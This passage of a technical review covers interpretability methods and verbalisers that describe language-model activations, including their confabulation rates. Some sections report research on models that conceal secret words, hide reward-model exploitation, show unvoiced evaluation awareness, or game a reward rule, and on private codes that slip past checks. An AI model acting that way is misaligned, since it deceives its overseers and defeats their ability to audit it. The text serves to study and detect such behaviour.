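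Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find any structure, since they routinely see much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer. Wu and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that nothing here is illusory, and that the results only show how distributed representations respond to interventions. That is true of the patched network, but the result of patching the whole MLP activation is more relevant to what the model does without intervention, and that patch had no useful effect.

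### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

Distributed alignment search can test a whole algorithm. It learns an invertible map φ from a network's representations to new vectors, and assigns some entries of these vectors to each variable of the algorithm. One test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to both representations.
2. Copy the entries for one variable from the second vector into the first.
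3. Apply φ in reverse and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that satisfies five assumptions:

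- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different representations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some representation that produces it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each representation identifies its input, so φ can work like a lookup table. The third ensures that the inverse of φ can always return a representation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

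The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which fail the fifth assumption, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues also used the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one variable, whether the first or the second name recurs, and uses it to pick the answer. With an eight-layer nonlinear network as φ, the accuracy was close to 100% at every point in Pythia-410M's training, including before the first step. The model began to do the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did.

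This is the problem of probe capacity again. A nonlinear φ can carry out a task that the network can't do, just as an MLP probe can compute a label itself. φ can also do more than a probe, because it learns both to read representations and to write ones that force the desired output. The names were probably easy to read even before training, since a linear probe could identify the recipient from an untrained Pythia model.

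Memorising matters here too, since φ had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. Training also didn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees exists. On a task of comparing vectors, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear φ. Tests on new words and on untrained networks therefore still help distinguish a real alignment from one that φ has constructed. These tests don't determine how complex φ may be. Sutter and colleagues have no general answer to that, and they note that even linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

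### Watching how a model extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train the model on a small new dataset instead of probing its representations. Many different functions fit a small dataset, so the one the model learns reveals its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to extrapolate by. If a model uses the positions of pieces on a board, it should learn new functions of those positions easily.

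Their inductive bias probe creates many small datasets. In the simplest version, each state of the world, such as an arrangement of pieces, gets a random label of 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each dataset and compare its predictions for pairs of new inputs:

respecting state = the probability of the same prediction, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − the probability of the same prediction, given different states

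A model that always predicts 1 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both are needed. Both depend only on whether states are the same, so they aren't affected by the choice between the labels "black" and "mine", which made the first probes of Othello-GPT misleading.

In their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of correct gravitational forces, but it predicted other forces poorly. The formulas they fitted to these predictions across many solar systems looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the data they used. Their Othello models tended to group positions by the legal next moves rather than by the full board.

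The failure shows that predicting orbits did not lead this model to Newton's mechanics, but the model may still have had a compact description of orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a model could predict a planet's position from Kepler's geometry without representing force. The comparison was also demanding, because Vafa and colleagues measured the transformer against an ideal learner that was given the planets' masses. The transformer would have had to infer those masses from positions, which is difficult for a light planet because its orbit hardly depends on its mass.

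Fine-tuning also changes the network, which may learn a shortcut from a small dataset even if the original model relied on the right structure. A poor result is therefore weak evidence about how the model did its original task, but better evidence about how it will handle new ones. Models that did better on the inductive bias probe were also better at learning new tasks based on the same structure.

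## Does a language model that describes activations report them or invent?

Most probes test for a property that a researcher chose beforehand, such as whether a noun is plural. A verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary text. It can therefore reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But many verbalisers are as large as the model they describe (the target) and contain as much knowledge about the world, which makes probe capacity a bigger problem than for any MLP probe. A verbaliser can also write a fluent, specific sentence whether or not the activations support it.

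### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training when the target and the verbaliser are the same model. It has four steps:

1. Run the target on a text and store the activation of one token at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "What is the name of the city?"
3. While the verbaliser processes this prompt, replace the placeholder's vector with the stored activation.
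4. Let the verbaliser write its answer.

This can work because a model's layers already take as input vectors that the same model produced. But the model was not trained on vectors inserted in unfamiliar places, so later methods add training. In LatentQA, also from 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned a verbaliser on questions with known answers. For example, a chatbot's prompt might include an instruction to act like a pirate. The verbaliser gets activations from the conversation and a question about the chatbot's tone, and the correct answer comes from the instruction.

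Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two further kinds of training: yes–no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. They trained each verbaliser, which they call an activation oracle, on about a million examples. If h is the placeholder's vector after the oracle's second layer and v is the activation to be read, they replace h with

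h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can read vectors from different layers, or the difference between two vectors, without any adjustment.

### Good scores without any activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined six tests that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. In one, the target reads a text about a country and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. The other five cover similar facts, such as an athlete's sport.

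As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Input | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser fine-tuned on LatentQA | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary language model | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had many attempts at each question. Li and colleagues patched the activation into every layer in turn and counted Patchscopes as right if any output contained the correct answer.

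The activations were the verbalisers' only source for which country the text was about, so the baseline doesn't show that the verbalisers failed to use them. But a verbaliser could read "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own training. The test can't distinguish this from reading the target model's information about American currency.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the activations hold enough of the text for this shortcut, known as text inversion. They trained a copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer 15 activations. Then they gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, which averaged 0.64 accuracy across the six tests. The fine-tuned verbaliser reading the same layer averaged 0.61.

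They write that inversion always did better at this layer, but in their figures the verbaliser was more accurate on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). The verbaliser's advantage may only reflect the limit of 20 tokens per answer, which penalises a model that hasn't learned to answer briefly.

### Questions about people who don't exist

A fairer test needs facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a board game. They fine-tuned the target on the biographies, then asked a verbaliser that was not trained on them about the target's activations.

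Li and colleagues used three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes fitted the stereotypes a name might suggest. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they also made up the attributes. The table gives accuracy on country of origin for Llama 3.

| Version | Fine-tuned verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.02 |
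| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbaliser was accurate only when the attributes could be guessed from the name. On the shuffled version, its answers matched the original attributes better than they matched the ones the target model had learned, so the answers came from the verbaliser's own associations.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the activations may not have contained the facts in readable form. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on a larger version of the made-up data, with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

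In a more telling reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3, which had not been trained on them. A verbaliser that only reported what was in the activations should have scored 0, but this one averaged 0.27 and scored 0.45 on favourite foods. Some of its correct answers were lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers, but even the list of answers to guess from couldn't have come from the ordinary Llama 3.

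### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version and got a better result. The target model was given only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", so text inversion could recover only the name. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference to its accuracy.

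They also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so it can't have learned these secrets in training.

Both results suggest that oracles can report something found in neither the text nor their training data. But the oracles are wrong most of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle usually answers even when its confidence is low.

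### Autoencoders that pass through English

LatentQA and activation oracles need questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation, r(z). Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

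L = the average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always predicting the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of what predicting the mean would give.

Both models start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Without a warm start, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude for the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude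 is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

After the warm start, FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's output close to what it produced after the warm start. FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

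### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the texts and found false claims at a substantial rate. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, for instance, a description might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. A claim that the text contradicts or doesn't support is called a confabulation. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat through training. The researchers thought it might fall, because deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

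Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judge split each description into claims and compared them with the text. A second judge saw only the description and used it to answer questions about the text or pick the true continuation from ten candidates. All figures are percentages.

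| Target | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions right | Continuations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 82.7 | 99.0 |

So the descriptions are informative but mostly unsupported. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly refers to somebody's real name, but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames look a little like the true one.

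The first judge saw only the text up to the token in question, so it could count a correct report of a word the model was planning to write next as unsupported. The true error rate may therefore be somewhat lower, though this can't explain the three wrong names.

Lek and colleagues also reran the training on three models and found that confabulation rose with FVE. Their confabulation index averages the share of bad claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its starting value. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Any two things that rise over a training run will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But it does show that more training can't be relied on to fix the problem, at least in these models.

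### Starting from false descriptions

If the reconstruction loss favoured true descriptions, training should correct a verbaliser that starts out with false ones. Lek and colleagues cite an initialisation experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder started from the usual summaries, written by Claude. The other started from statements Claude wrote that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model later graded the claims for plausibility, meaning how true they were of the text.

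| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible after warm start | Plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the ordinary one in fraction of variance explained (FVE), though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's claims became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

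The false summaries had some value as descriptions, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. That word matters a great deal. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, they still reached an FVE of 0.67. They used one small model and 20,000 documents, so a larger autoencoder might behave differently. They cite figures for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either of the researchers' own results.

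Training removed some falsehoods. When Claude ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's output in fewer than 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

### Why reconstruction allows false claims

Take a verbaliser and a reconstructor that work well together, and let s be any rewriting that can be undone, such as exchanging "Peru" and "Norway" everywhere. If the verbaliser applies s and the reconstructor undoes it, the output is

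r(s⁻¹(s(z))) = r(z)

The reconstructions and the loss stay the same, but every statement about Peru now names Norway instead. Contrast-consistent search had the same weakness, since reversing a probe's answers left its loss unchanged. The warm start and the penalty discourage strange wording, but they don't prevent a wrong name in an otherwise normal sentence.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes of this kind in small autoencoders trained on made-up stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, dependence on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while dependence on true claims remained.

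Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders' descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against codes hidden in the phrasing or order. But these changes preserve the facts in a description (Norway just becomes "Norvège" in French), so the tests would miss a code in which one fact stands for another.

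False details can also survive because the reconstructor hardly uses them. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, and the change noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so 2% is a lower bound. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, though, and paraphrasing didn't, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the general topic. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the topic. Much of the detail may not be in the activation, and the verbaliser, which learned to write like Claude's summaries, may fill it in.

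Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can pick out an activation without describing it truly. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second claim, which is the one a safety researcher cares about, could be false without making the reconstruction worse. The error rates measured so far cover claims about the text. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the model is doing, because there is usually nothing to check them against.

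### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and don't recommend taking single claims at face value. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true in their tests. They then check the resulting hypothesis by other means.

This has worked in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. An oracle might also have said "Russian", but only if someone had thought to ask, and the question would have suggested the answer.

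Researchers can also edit descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. In another test, the model had learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random vector did.

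These interventions are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbaliser. A vector that means "mouse" could change the rhyme even if the original description was wrong about the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment shows a causal link between the state and the choice of number, but say the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

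### Does the model suspect a test?

The most important use so far is detecting evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts did, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

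The measure also moved as predicted. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

As Šekrst and Geld object, a state that tracked benchmark formatting would respond the same way to the comparison and to the rewriting. Linear probes for evaluation awareness had this problem. Steering is a better test, because the steering vectors came from a matched control and a prompt in which the model was told it was being tested, though a direction can also encode things other than the concept it is named after.

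Labels for unspoken awareness would help. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. None of their ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian lens readings or activation oracles reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations.

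They didn't test natural language autoencoders. Their label is also narrower than its name suggests. When the prompt included a reminder of the model's rule, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to the MMLU exam questions, 14.8% of answers to real user requests, and 5.0% of answers to the safety benchmark HarmBench.

### Help for auditors

In another experiment, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. Agents that had an autoencoder and could chat with the model could identify the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

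The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights may have contained information about the flaws, just as the weights of Li and colleagues' verbaliser contained information about the invented people. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the target model contains any information the copy started with. But it makes the success weaker evidence that the verbaliser read the information from the activations.

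Some evidence suggests that the activations did contribute. Another autoencoder for the same model, trained on a later layer, never mentioned reward models, though it did mention some of the individual flaws. Experiments with secret words also support this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders unchanged to fine-tuned models that conceal a word, and the word appears in the descriptions of 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues had the verbaliser describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models. In both cases the verbaliser came from the original model, which had not been trained to conceal a word.

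### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the squared error. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could be describing. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), and the error is still 2. A true and useful statement has earned nothing.

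Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbaliser earns more when its description helps. If the noisy copy lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" settles the matter.

Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims compared with standard training, from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Most of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, doesn't require claims to be true.

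### Better oracles and ways to check them

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced the LatentQA training data because they suspected that it encourages guessing, since activations often don't contain the answers to its questions. In the new data, a language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, so text inversion (recovering the text from the activations) is less useful.

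They also released AObench, a set of tests designed with text inversion in mind. The new questions raised the average chance-adjusted score on it from 0.244 to 0.310. The score rose to 0.435 when they read several layers at once, trained on text the target had written, and injected the activations more strongly. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often.

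Some earlier failures came from the scoring method. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, and on a test for sycophancy, one had an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUC was 0.83, so the oracle was detecting relevant information that its answers didn't show.

Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also tried keeping only the items on which at least eight of ten answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free text. If an auditor can list the possible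 answers, it is better to have the oracle score each one. But agreement doesn't protect against a consistent bias, since a verbaliser that infers a person's country from their name could give the same wrong answer ten times.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target with extra linear classifiers that push it to keep chosen content readable in its activations. In the made-up scenes, new autoencoders then described that content almost perfectly and developed no codes. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, they described it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. But a separate linear probe could separate the true claims from the false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. An auditor could therefore use a probe to check the verbaliser, but only for content chosen before the target was trained.
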